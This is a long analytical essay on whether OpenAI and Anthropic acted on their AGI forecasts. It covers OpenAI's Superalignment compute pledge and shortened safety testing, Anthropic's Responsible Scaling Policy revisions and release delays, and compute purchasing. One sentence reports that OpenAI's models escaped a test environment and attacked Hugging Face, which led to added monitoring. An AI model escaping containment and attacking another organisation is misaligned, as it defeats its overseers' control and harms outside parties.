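Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. At the end of that year OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered its members a chance to find other jobs in the company. She said she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She also said that OpenAI had become less focused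 on research and more on products during her time there.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, so the jury heard the parts of her story that suited him. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she placed the end of Superalignment in late 2024, about six months after Kahn reported it. Either she or the site got that date wrong, but a mistake about another team hardly weakens her account of losing her own team.

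Mission Alignment is a weaker example, despite its name. OpenAI set up the team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission and disbanded it in early 2026, when it had seven employees. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that all seven moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Seven people promoting the company's mission could not have used much compute, and closing the team probably had little effect on technical alignment research.

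The changes in 2026 affected more important work. In July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks.

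OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree senior staff in different teams are now responsible for the work, but disagree about whether to call that a team. The dispute shows that outsiders can learn little from an organisation chart, because OpenAI could rearrange every safety team without cutting any research, or keep every team but deny them the chips they need.

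### Shorter tests before release

Testing time is a better measure, because Altman and Brockman had said in May 2024 that OpenAI should put its safety effort into rigorous testing. Eleven months later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its new model, o3. GPT-4 had been tested for six months before its release in 2023. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

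OpenAI had committed to retraining versions of its models for dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons, to see how much help a determined person could get from them, but according to the report, it had done this only with older and less capable models. Testers also sometimes examined an unfinished version of a model that OpenAI went on developing, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

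OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Heidecke, who was still in charge of safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. This is partly plausible, because a computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, and GPT-4 was one of the first models OpenAI tested this way, so its tests probably took longer. But automation helps less with finding dangers nobody has thought of, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI had not repeated the retraining tests on newer models.

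People involved blamed the shorter tests on competition from Meta, Google and xAI. According to Windows Central, one tester told the newspaper that demand for the technology made OpenAI want to release it faster. Any software company would have felt both pressures, whatever it believed about AGI.

OpenAI did make a large sacrifice for safety in August 2026, after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It paused some training and added monitoring that increases compute use by about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that means 20 extra units of compute for every 100 used for the monitored work, monitoring takes up a sixth of the total.

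The number is similar to the one from 2023 by coincidence, and this spending is for monitoring, which is meant to catch misbehaviour by models that OpenAI already runs. Still, it suggests that OpenAI can spend roughly this much on safety. OpenAI was persuaded to do so by an attack on another company, after its own forecast of superintelligence within the decade had apparently failed to persuade it.

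### Why OpenAI did not deliver

One explanation is that only part of the company believed in the plan. Only Sutskever and Leike, who would run the team, signed the announcement. Sutskever later tried to remove Altman, and Leike did not sign the letter in which many employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back, as Fast Company Middle East notes. In a May 2024 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter described OpenAI as competing factions, in which Altman's side might have wanted Superalignment, tolerated it or liked the publicity. Another replied that if the faction with the power cared only about publicity, the effort was in practice "safety-washing", whatever Sutskever and Leike believed.

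But people outside their faction also believed in superintelligence. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, recalls a night in mid-2023 after early results on training models to reason. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. He wrote this three years later, while arguing for stronger safeguards, and "in our lifetime" is a much longer period than "this decade". If his memory is accurate, though, researchers on both sides of the split took superintelligence seriously and may have differed mainly over what to do about it first.

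Recruiting was certainly one purpose of the announcement. Its first paragraph asks researchers to apply, and its last section tells machine-learning experts who have never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch". A promise of scarce chips helps attract such people, and a company that only wanted to attract them would not need to define the number. But the recruits would soon find out how many chips they had, so an empty promise would not fool them for long. Someone who sincerely wanted to solve the problem in four years would have needed to recruit too. The factions commenter also argued that a publicity campaign would have targeted policymakers, most of whom had never heard of Superalignment.

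OpenAI's wording gives some support to the view that safety work simply moved elsewhere, since the company had always expected many teams to contribute. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the possible advantages of moving alignment researchers into the main research arm, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who sit with the people training a new model can influence it earlier. Some of OpenAI's recent work also resembles the 2023 plan. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes expanded chain-of-thought monitoring, in which the company checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds alignment tests when the company starts using a model internally.

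This explanation fits the events of 2026 better than those of 2024. Executives had refused requests before researchers were moved in May 2024, so the move can't explain those refusals. Reports of shorter testing in 2025 are also evidence against the idea that OpenAI had shifted the same effort to its current models.

As an explanation, product demand fits the widest range of evidence, including Leike's complaint, Campbell's testimony and the testers' accounts. ChatGPT had come out only seven months before the announcement, and serving its users took chips that the team could have used. Sutskever and Leike most likely made the promise in earnest. Other leaders could easily agree to it because nobody had defined what it would require, and the team lost out once it had to compete with products for chips. The fight over Altman then weakened the team's position further. On this account, OpenAI's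 forecast led it to create the team but not to protect the team's budget for even a year.

### The records that could settle it

OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing how it divided its compute in each quarter since mid-2023. The explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Only one faction believed in the plan | The team's share falls after November 2023, while other long-term research keeps its share |
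| Products won the competition for chips | All long-term research loses share as the number of customers grows |
| It was mainly a recruiting message | No budget ever sets 20% aside, even in July 2023 |
| The work moved elsewhere | After May 2024, other teams spend at least as much on aligning future models as Superalignment did |

Budgets alone would leave some doubt about motives, because the boardroom fight happened while ChatGPT was growing quickly, and either could have caused a fall in the team's compute in late 2023. Emails from the weeks before the announcement might show who approved the 20%, whether anyone calculated how many chips it would require, and whether executives discussed how they would refuse requests. A list of all requests for extra compute, with the decisions, would show whether executives refused this team more often than others.

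OpenAI may have kept its promise on the loosest reading. Its compute has grown so much that a fifth of its 2023 supply could now be a small part of what it uses for alignment and monitoring across the company. But that would do little toward the goal of aligning superintelligence within four years. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI has not announced that it has solved the problem. In September 2026, Pachocki was still describing AI as an intellect that people don't fully understand.

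## Anthropic's promises to hold back, 2021 to 2026

Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI in May 2024. Other former OpenAI staff had founded the rival lab in 2021 because they expected powerful AI soon and wanted to build it more carefully. That belief gave them reasons both to hold AI back and to be ahead of other labs when powerful AI arrived. Anthropic has done both, and its choices under pressure give some idea of when it favors one over the other.

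### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in 2020. He had clashed with Sam Altman over the Microsoft contract the year before, but he told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that there had been no single turning point. He had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders and wanted to work with people he trusted. That alone is weak evidence of what he believed about AGI, since people who fall out with their boss often start a competing company.

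Amodei's conduct at OpenAI is better evidence. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translates a profile from The Information, which drew on interviews with investors, employees and former employees. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team feared that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. He wrote memos on a computer with no internet connection and handed out printed copies. He also made much of his team's code private while OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share research. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI, but publicity is an unlikely motive for delaying an investment of that size.

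The profile also describes a long-standing fear that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. In the racing model above, such a fear is a reason to hurry.

The founders disagreed about how to fund their lab. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Bloomberg that some colleagues had wanted a non-profit, while he and Amodei preferred to keep their options open. They set the lab up as a public benefit corporation. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, urged Amodei to make it an ordinary start-up and invested even after Amodei refused.

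Amodei (2026) explains the theory behind Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If a careful lab succeeds, rivals will copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this works best when the careful lab is in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The theory can therefore justify either a faster release or a slower one. Thompson (2026) makes a more critical version of this point in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, arguing that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

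### The Claude that Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it. The company said in March 2023 that it had decided to use the model for safety research first, because it did not want to speed up AI progress by showing what the best models could do. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Anthropic thought publicly available models had come close enough to Claude for it to release Claude too.

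Anthropic kept Claude back for nearly a year only because it feared that a public release would make other companies hurry. Nobody had claimed that the 2022 model could help to build a weapon. An ordinary start-up with one of the best chatbots in the world would probably not have made this sacrifice.

The decision looks like a bigger sacrifice in hindsight than it did at the time. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a lead with consumers that Anthropic might have had, but few people in early 2022 knew how popular a chatbot would be. Anthropic was also a small company with little experience of running a product, so an early launch would have been difficult. It gave its reasons only after ChatGPT had come out, when saying it could have been first made it look good. Even so, the decision fits a belief that racing is dangerous better than it fits a wish for profit.

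Anthropic kept Claude private until a rival had released something similar. Releasing it then was reasonable, because holding it back could no longer prevent a race that had already begun.

### The fundraising document of 2023

A few weeks after releasing Claude, Anthropic was telling investors why it had to build leading models. TechCrunch, which obtained the pitch, reported in April 2023 that the company hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic predicted that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

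The prediction was convenient for raising money, because it implied that investors had to invest now or miss out for good. It also follows naturally from what the founders believed. If AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead could grow until nobody can close it. The same idea had made Anthropic cautious in 2022, when it worried about starting a race, but in 2023 the race was under way and the idea became a reason to try to win.

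Five months after making this prediction, Anthropic published a safety policy in which it promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The prediction implied that this promise would be hardest to keep in 2025 and 2026, when it was most likely to matter. If the models of those years were going to decide the race, Anthropic could permanently lose its place by pausing.

### How the 2023 policy was supposed to cause a pause

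The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), released in September 2023, sorted safety measures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's models at the time needed ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic described a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It left ASL-4 for later but promised to define the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

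The process went as follows:

1. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts an improvement in training methods as if it were extra computing power.
2. The tests would give a warning early, when a model still had only about a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected real danger.
3. If a model triggered the warning and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would turn them on and continue training.
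4. If the measures were not ready, it would pause training and check for a false alarm. After a false alarm it could write better tests, update the policy and resume.
5. If the model really was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume until it had defined that level and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and consider deleting them.

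Releasing an ASL-3 model also required that leading experts spend dozens of hours on each kind of threat trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and fail.

With the numbers in the first two steps, a model is always tested between the warning point and the danger point. Suppose the danger point is at 60 units of effective compute, so the warning point is at 10. A model that passes its test at 9 units is tested again at 36, which triggers the warning well before the danger point. If tests came only at every eightfold increase, the next one would be at 72 units, after the model had become dangerous.

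Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. It made no exception for competition, and in a footnote it ruled out using rivals' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and repeated the pause commitment to the British government in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

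In CSET's terms, Anthropic had tied its hands much more tightly than OpenAI did with its 20% compute pledge, because outsiders could read what should happen and in what order. Anthropic also expected the ASL-3 rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. But Anthropic itself ran the tests and interpreted the results, and it could change the policy with its board's approval.

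### Revisions before 2026, and a week in February

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times. The changelog in the July version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) covers all eight revisions, and Anthropic still listed that version as the latest on 2 December.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
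| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; no unconditional promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; a reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
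| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, can request external review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated research; only some staff must receive unredacted risk reports |

Many of the early changes have sensible explanations. After the first year, Anthropic admitted it had finished one set of tests three days late, and said the three-month deadline encouraged rushed work. It also said nobody could yet measure a sixfold margin reliably.

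Version 2.2 looks more suspicious, because it relaxed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk, since a terrorist was more likely to trick a public model into helping. That may be true, but the timing suggests that the cost of meeting the standard prompted the change.

By then Anthropic had also added an exception for competition. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it wrote that if a rival passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In the 2023 footnote, it had rejected this kind of argument.

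The policy was tested between these revisions, in mid-February 2025, when senior safety staff told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, due for release within days, might help someone make a biological weapon. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the company's "frontier red team", which looks for dangerous abilities in new models, offered to work through the night and finish testing in 72 hours. Amodei told them that they would do a bad job that way and should take longer.

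After almost a week the team concluded that the model was still at ASL-2, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful". The story comes largely from him and his staff, who had strong reasons to share it with a magazine, but it describes the policy working as intended. In their account, Anthropic received a specific warning, stopped to check, and released the model only after the check was complete.

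The delay cost Anthropic little, though. Compared with the 72-hour offer, Amodei gave up perhaps four days. Anthropic's revenue reached a rate of $2 billion a year that April, so even a full week of lost sales would have cost less than $40 million. A nervous investor could have cost it more, but a company caught releasing a model that helped terrorists would have had much bigger problems. A careful drug company would have made the same choice without any view on AGI.

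Three months later Anthropic could not rule out that a new model had reached the ASL-3 threshold for weapons, so it turned on the stricter safeguards, including automated filters that block conversations about making weapons. Anthropic (2026) says these measures were feasible "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". This is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, but again it knew how to build the safeguards.

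### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. The next research threshold, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, required security strong enough to keep out the spies of powerful states, and Anthropic did not have that security.

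Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the strict safeguards in the second group and wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old requirements it promised public safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders would review some of these reports.

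Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but the delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor near the front has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse. Neither case covers a close race in which one rival is careless. OpenAI's promise to stop competing had a similar gap, at least on one reading.

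Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but passing did not show that they could help someone make a weapon, and longer laboratory studies finished only after better models had come out. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards. RAND, a research organisation, had said the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

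These are real difficulties, but for the last one, the 2023 policy already committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not build the safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic instead treated the impossibility of building them as a reason to drop the requirement. It considered making the higher levels easy to meet and rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy, but in its announcement it did not discuss keeping the promise and pausing.

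Its reason for not doing so was competition. In the new policy it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic repeated the argument in June. According to Quartz (2026), it said a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without giving the world a chance to deliberate. It also said any agreement would need checks because labs can easily hide a training run.

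In the racing model, this is the case where a lab's caution protects nobody if the lab loses. The argument is sound if rivals are close and careless. But Anthropic admitted in the same policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected to have to, so the change resulted from its forecast as much as from competition. A company that thought the dangerous thresholds were decades away could have kept the pledge without giving anything up.

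Critics focused more on what remained of the promise than on the reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. He also asks why any other lab should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, confirms that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

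Anthropic always called the policy a living document, and it followed its own procedure for changing it. But in 2023 it had also said that it expected most changes to be incremental, and it had described a substantial loosening only as a response to an extreme emergency. Anthropic then rewrote the policy completely with no such emergency, abandoning the main thing the procedure was meant to protect.

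Some of the later revisions responded to complaints. In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by July it had added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment applied. This adds little, since any company is free to consider pausing.

Anthropic is now close to facing difficult decisions under its July threshold for automated research. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, with automated research plausibly part of the cause. METR's November estimate of 1.9 times the old pace is just short of that, but it is uncertain enough that Anthropic could already have crossed the threshold. The 2025 policy would have required at least ASL-4 security after a dramatic acceleration. Under the new policy, crossing the threshold leads to more scrutiny, but to a delay only if one of the conditions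 about competitors applies.

### Keeping Mythos from the public

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for four months. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February 2026, the month it dropped the pledge, but its defences against people who might use the model for hacking were not ready. It gave a preview to a small number of partners so that they could strengthen their own systems. The public got access in June, once the safeguards were in place.

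No rule required Anthropic to take this step. The 2025 policy listed hacking only as an ability to keep assessing, for which the company might consider restricted access or a gradual release. Version 3.0 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. The decision seems to have depended more on what Amodei's staff had seen the model could do than on the policy.

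The wait probably cost Anthropic much more than the Claude 3.7 delay did. By August Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $70 billion a year. If it averaged half that rate during the four months, and a general release of Mythos would have raised sales by 5%, the company gave up about $580 million. Both assumptions are guesses. Anthropic also let rivals catch up by some months in a market where a new model can change the rankings within weeks.

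Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait. If criminals had used Mythos to break into banks or hospitals, Anthropic might have faced lawsuits and a ban. A model available only to selected partners attracts a lot of attention, and a shortage of chips could have made it hard to serve everyone at first. Anthropic could keep using Mythos in its own research, so the delay did not have to slow work on its next model.

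Amodei disclosed the four months in October, in an argument with Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation. Calvin had listed nine things that Anthropic had done in the past year, including huge orders for computing power and changes to its safety commitments, as signs that it mainly wanted to win the race to superintelligence. He suggested that if OpenAI had done the same, Anthropic's employees would have taken it as proof of greed. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money or slowed it down, including turning away customers under Chinese control.

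Both lists are selective, but they are compatible, because a company can give up revenue for safety while still trying to win. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), often a harsh critic, accepts part of Amodei's case. He writes that the company sometimes does things he greatly appreciates, "including at substantial cost", and sometimes deeply disappoints him.

### When holding back lasts

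These decisions suggest that Anthropic holds back when its staff can point to a specific harm that a model might cause soon, but not when the reason is a general forecast about where AI is going. The best test of this is February 2026, when Anthropic restricted a model that could help hackers and withdrew a promise about dangers that it only expected. It had the same leaders and faced the same rivals when it made both choices.

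| Decision | Reason for restraint | What Anthropic held back | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | A release might speed up the race | Release, for nearly a year | An early lead with consumers |
| Claude 3.7, 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | Release, for several days | Under $40 million in sales |
| Mythos, 2026 | Hacking ability | General release, for four months | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars and some of its lead |
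| Pause pledge, 2023 to 2026 | Future models might outrun safeguards | Nothing before the pledge ended | Little beyond the cost of ASL-3 safeguards |

The first Claude is an exception. Anthropic held it back in 2022 for a general reason and, as it turned out, gave up a lot by doing so. At the time it was a small company with few customers, and no rival had released a comparable chatbot. By 2026 it had investors and competitors who would punish a pause. The founders may have found the general reason as persuasive as before and simply had more to lose by acting on it.

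"Shown" is also too strong, because a plausible and specific threat was enough for Anthropic. The fear about Claude 3.7 turned out to be wrong, and the company adopted ASL-3 safeguards while the evidence was still ambiguous.

The specific threats also differed from the general forecast because each came with a task that would end the delay, such as finishing a week of tests or building filters against hackers. A pause over the general risk from AI has no obvious end, which makes it much harder to plan or to explain to investors. The specific threats led Anthropic to delay releases, which did not stop it from training its next model, while the pledge was about stopping training. For a lab that expects AI to speed up its own improvement, a delay in training matters far more than a delay in sales, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic responds to specific evidence or simply accepts delays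 that leave its position in the race mostly intact.

Investors may not even dislike short delays. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks to improve its protection against hacking (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), and the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If markets reward this kind of caution, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes.

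A more revealing case would be a model shown to be dangerous, with no known safeguard and a careless rival close behind. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause in that situation, but the current one lets the company's leaders decide when it arises.

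## How much computing power to buy if AGI is near

Anthropic's leaders can decide whether to pause once a dangerous model exists, but they have to order computing power a year or two before they use it. An order for data centres is therefore a bet on what AI will be able to do by then and what customers will pay for it. Expecting AGI within three years might seem a reason to buy all the compute available. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't doing that. Amodei's answer, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, is probably the most detailed that the head of a lab has given in public.

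### Why Anthropic did not buy more

Amodei's milestone is a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as a person does. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. He split the remaining 10% evenly between shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan and the possibility that AI stays weak at tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars. He also thought it was likely to arrive within one to three years, but he called this a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing".

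Patel couldn't reconcile this with Amodei's claim, in an earlier interview, that Anthropic bought compute more responsibly than its competitors. AI workers of that quality would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so a lab that expected them soon should want the biggest data centre it could get. Caution seemed rational to him only for someone with more moderate timelines.

Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but much less confident about how soon it would bring in revenue. Once the geniuses exist, he said, trillions of dollars in revenue might take a year or two to arrive, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Large companies need legal and security approval before they adopt a new tool, and a new drug has to go through trials and manufacturing however quickly an AI invents it.

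Amodei said Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024, and to about $10 billion in 2025. Two more years of tenfold growth would take it to $100 billion by late 2026 and $1 trillion by late 2027. A lab that trusted this trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, no hedge could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would be just $250 billion by late 2027. Anthropic had therefore bought enough compute for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for revenue to keep growing tenfold. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with the big cloud companies, which are committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

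Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. If existing companies were slow to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies, or the lab could put them to work on AI research. Amodei asked whether a lab would gain substantially more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded there would be some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

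Amodei also argued that research spending has diminishing returns. Suppose a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Moving another $20 billion into training gives it 1.4 times as much training compute. Models improve roughly with the logarithm of compute, so if a tenfold increase yields one step of progress, a 1.4-fold increase yields about 15% of a step. Amodei thought the lab might do better to spend the money on serving customers or paying engineers.

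Patel replied that even with diminishing returns, another genius could be worth a lot. Anthropic's 2023 prediction to investors supports him. It said the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would pull too far ahead for anyone to catch. If so, 15% of a step could have been worth much more than $20 billion of sales. By 2026 Amodei was describing a more gradual advantage. He guessed that AI coding tools were speeding up work by 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier.

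### Purchases that fit two forecasts

Patel argued that even on the slow end of Amodei's forecast, a lab that expects to automate people's work within three years should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest, because people earn about $50 trillion a year in wages. Amodei answered with rough figures for the whole industry, which he thought was tripling its construction every year. He estimated that each gigawatt (about the output of a nuclear reactor) costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Multiplying his figures gives the last column.

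| Year | Industry's compute, gigawatts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | about 100 | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | about 300 | $3–4.5 trillion |

Amodei said this figure was exactly what Patel had predicted, although it is less than half of $10 trillion. Patel pointed out that the figure covered every company combined. He supposed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of $100 billion a year. Amodei said Patel's numbers were too small, but wouldn't give the right ones. The Decoder notes that Anthropic reportedly planned to invest in at least 10 gigawatts over the next few years, while OpenAI announced deals in 2025 alone for more than 30.

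The industry's total compute is weak evidence of what any one lab believes, because no single company decides it and some of the buyers are cloud companies that can rent their chips to anyone. If Amodei expects other companies to build most of that compute, he may be right about the total, but Anthropic is then not taking the risk that Patel thought it should take, given Amodei's forecast.

Patel finally said that Amodei's view seemed compatible with thinking AI is ten years away from producing trillions of dollars of value. "That's just not my view," Amodei replied. He found it hard to imagine that AI revenue wouldn't reach trillions before 2030. In his slowest plausible case, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when the industry earns a few hundred billion dollars, and customers take another two years to adopt them.

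Anyone can check that prediction in 2030, but it only restates Amodei's belief, and Patel's objection was that Anthropic's purchases didn't reflect that belief. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, partly agrees with both. It says Anthropic's actions "do not seem to fully reflect this optimism", but adds that a company growing tenfold a year fails if it overextends.

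### Why a believer might order little

An example with invented numbers shows that Amodei's position is at least consistent. In it, a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive on time, and it can place a large or small order for compute. Amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| Order | Cost | Earnings if AGI is on time | Earnings if AGI is late | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 1.0 = **0.15** |
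| Small | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.2 = **0.15** |

The two orders have the same average profit, but the large one loses $0.7 trillion if AGI is late, which would bankrupt any lab. The small one makes money either way. A lab that wants to survive would choose the small order, even though it thinks AGI is as likely to come on time as late.

A sceptic who gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving on time would also choose the small order, because it gains $0.11 trillion on average while the large one loses $0.53 trillion. An outsider who sees a small order therefore can't tell whether the buyer expects AGI soon.

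If the chance that AGI arrives on time is above 50%, the large order is better on average, but a bankrupt lab may lose more than the money it owes. It would miss the profits when AGI finally came and have no say in how people used it. If the lab values those losses at another $1 trillion, it needs to be about 69% sure that AGI will arrive on time before it places the large order. Amodei was only about 50% sure of his short forecast.

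A large order is stronger evidence that the buyer believes AGI is near, but only if the buyer would bear the loss. Suppose the lab can lose just $0.1 trillion of its own money, and lenders, investors and suppliers would lose the rest. The large order is then a better choice for the lab than the small one if the chance of AGI arriving on time is above 20%. So a buyer who thinks AGI will probably be late might still place a huge order if most of the money belongs to other people.

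### When revenue outran the orders

Anthropic bought too little computing power, a mistake Amodei had preferred to buying too much. Its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which he said the company hadn't planned for. By August, revenue was reportedly running at $70 billion a year. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought it to between $38 billion and $46 billion.

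After the first-quarter surge, Amodei said that Anthropic was planning for its compute to grow tenfold a year and could sign more deals with Google and Amazon. He doesn't seem to have announced an earlier date for AGI since. If his forecast stayed the same while his plans grew, customer demand probably caused the change, and any software company with the same sales would have ordered more chips. Amodei might reply that he had been unsure how fast revenue follows the technology, and the surge settled that. This would explain the bigger orders without a change in his timeline, but it would also mean that his AGI forecast had not been enough to justify them.

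### OpenAI's changing total

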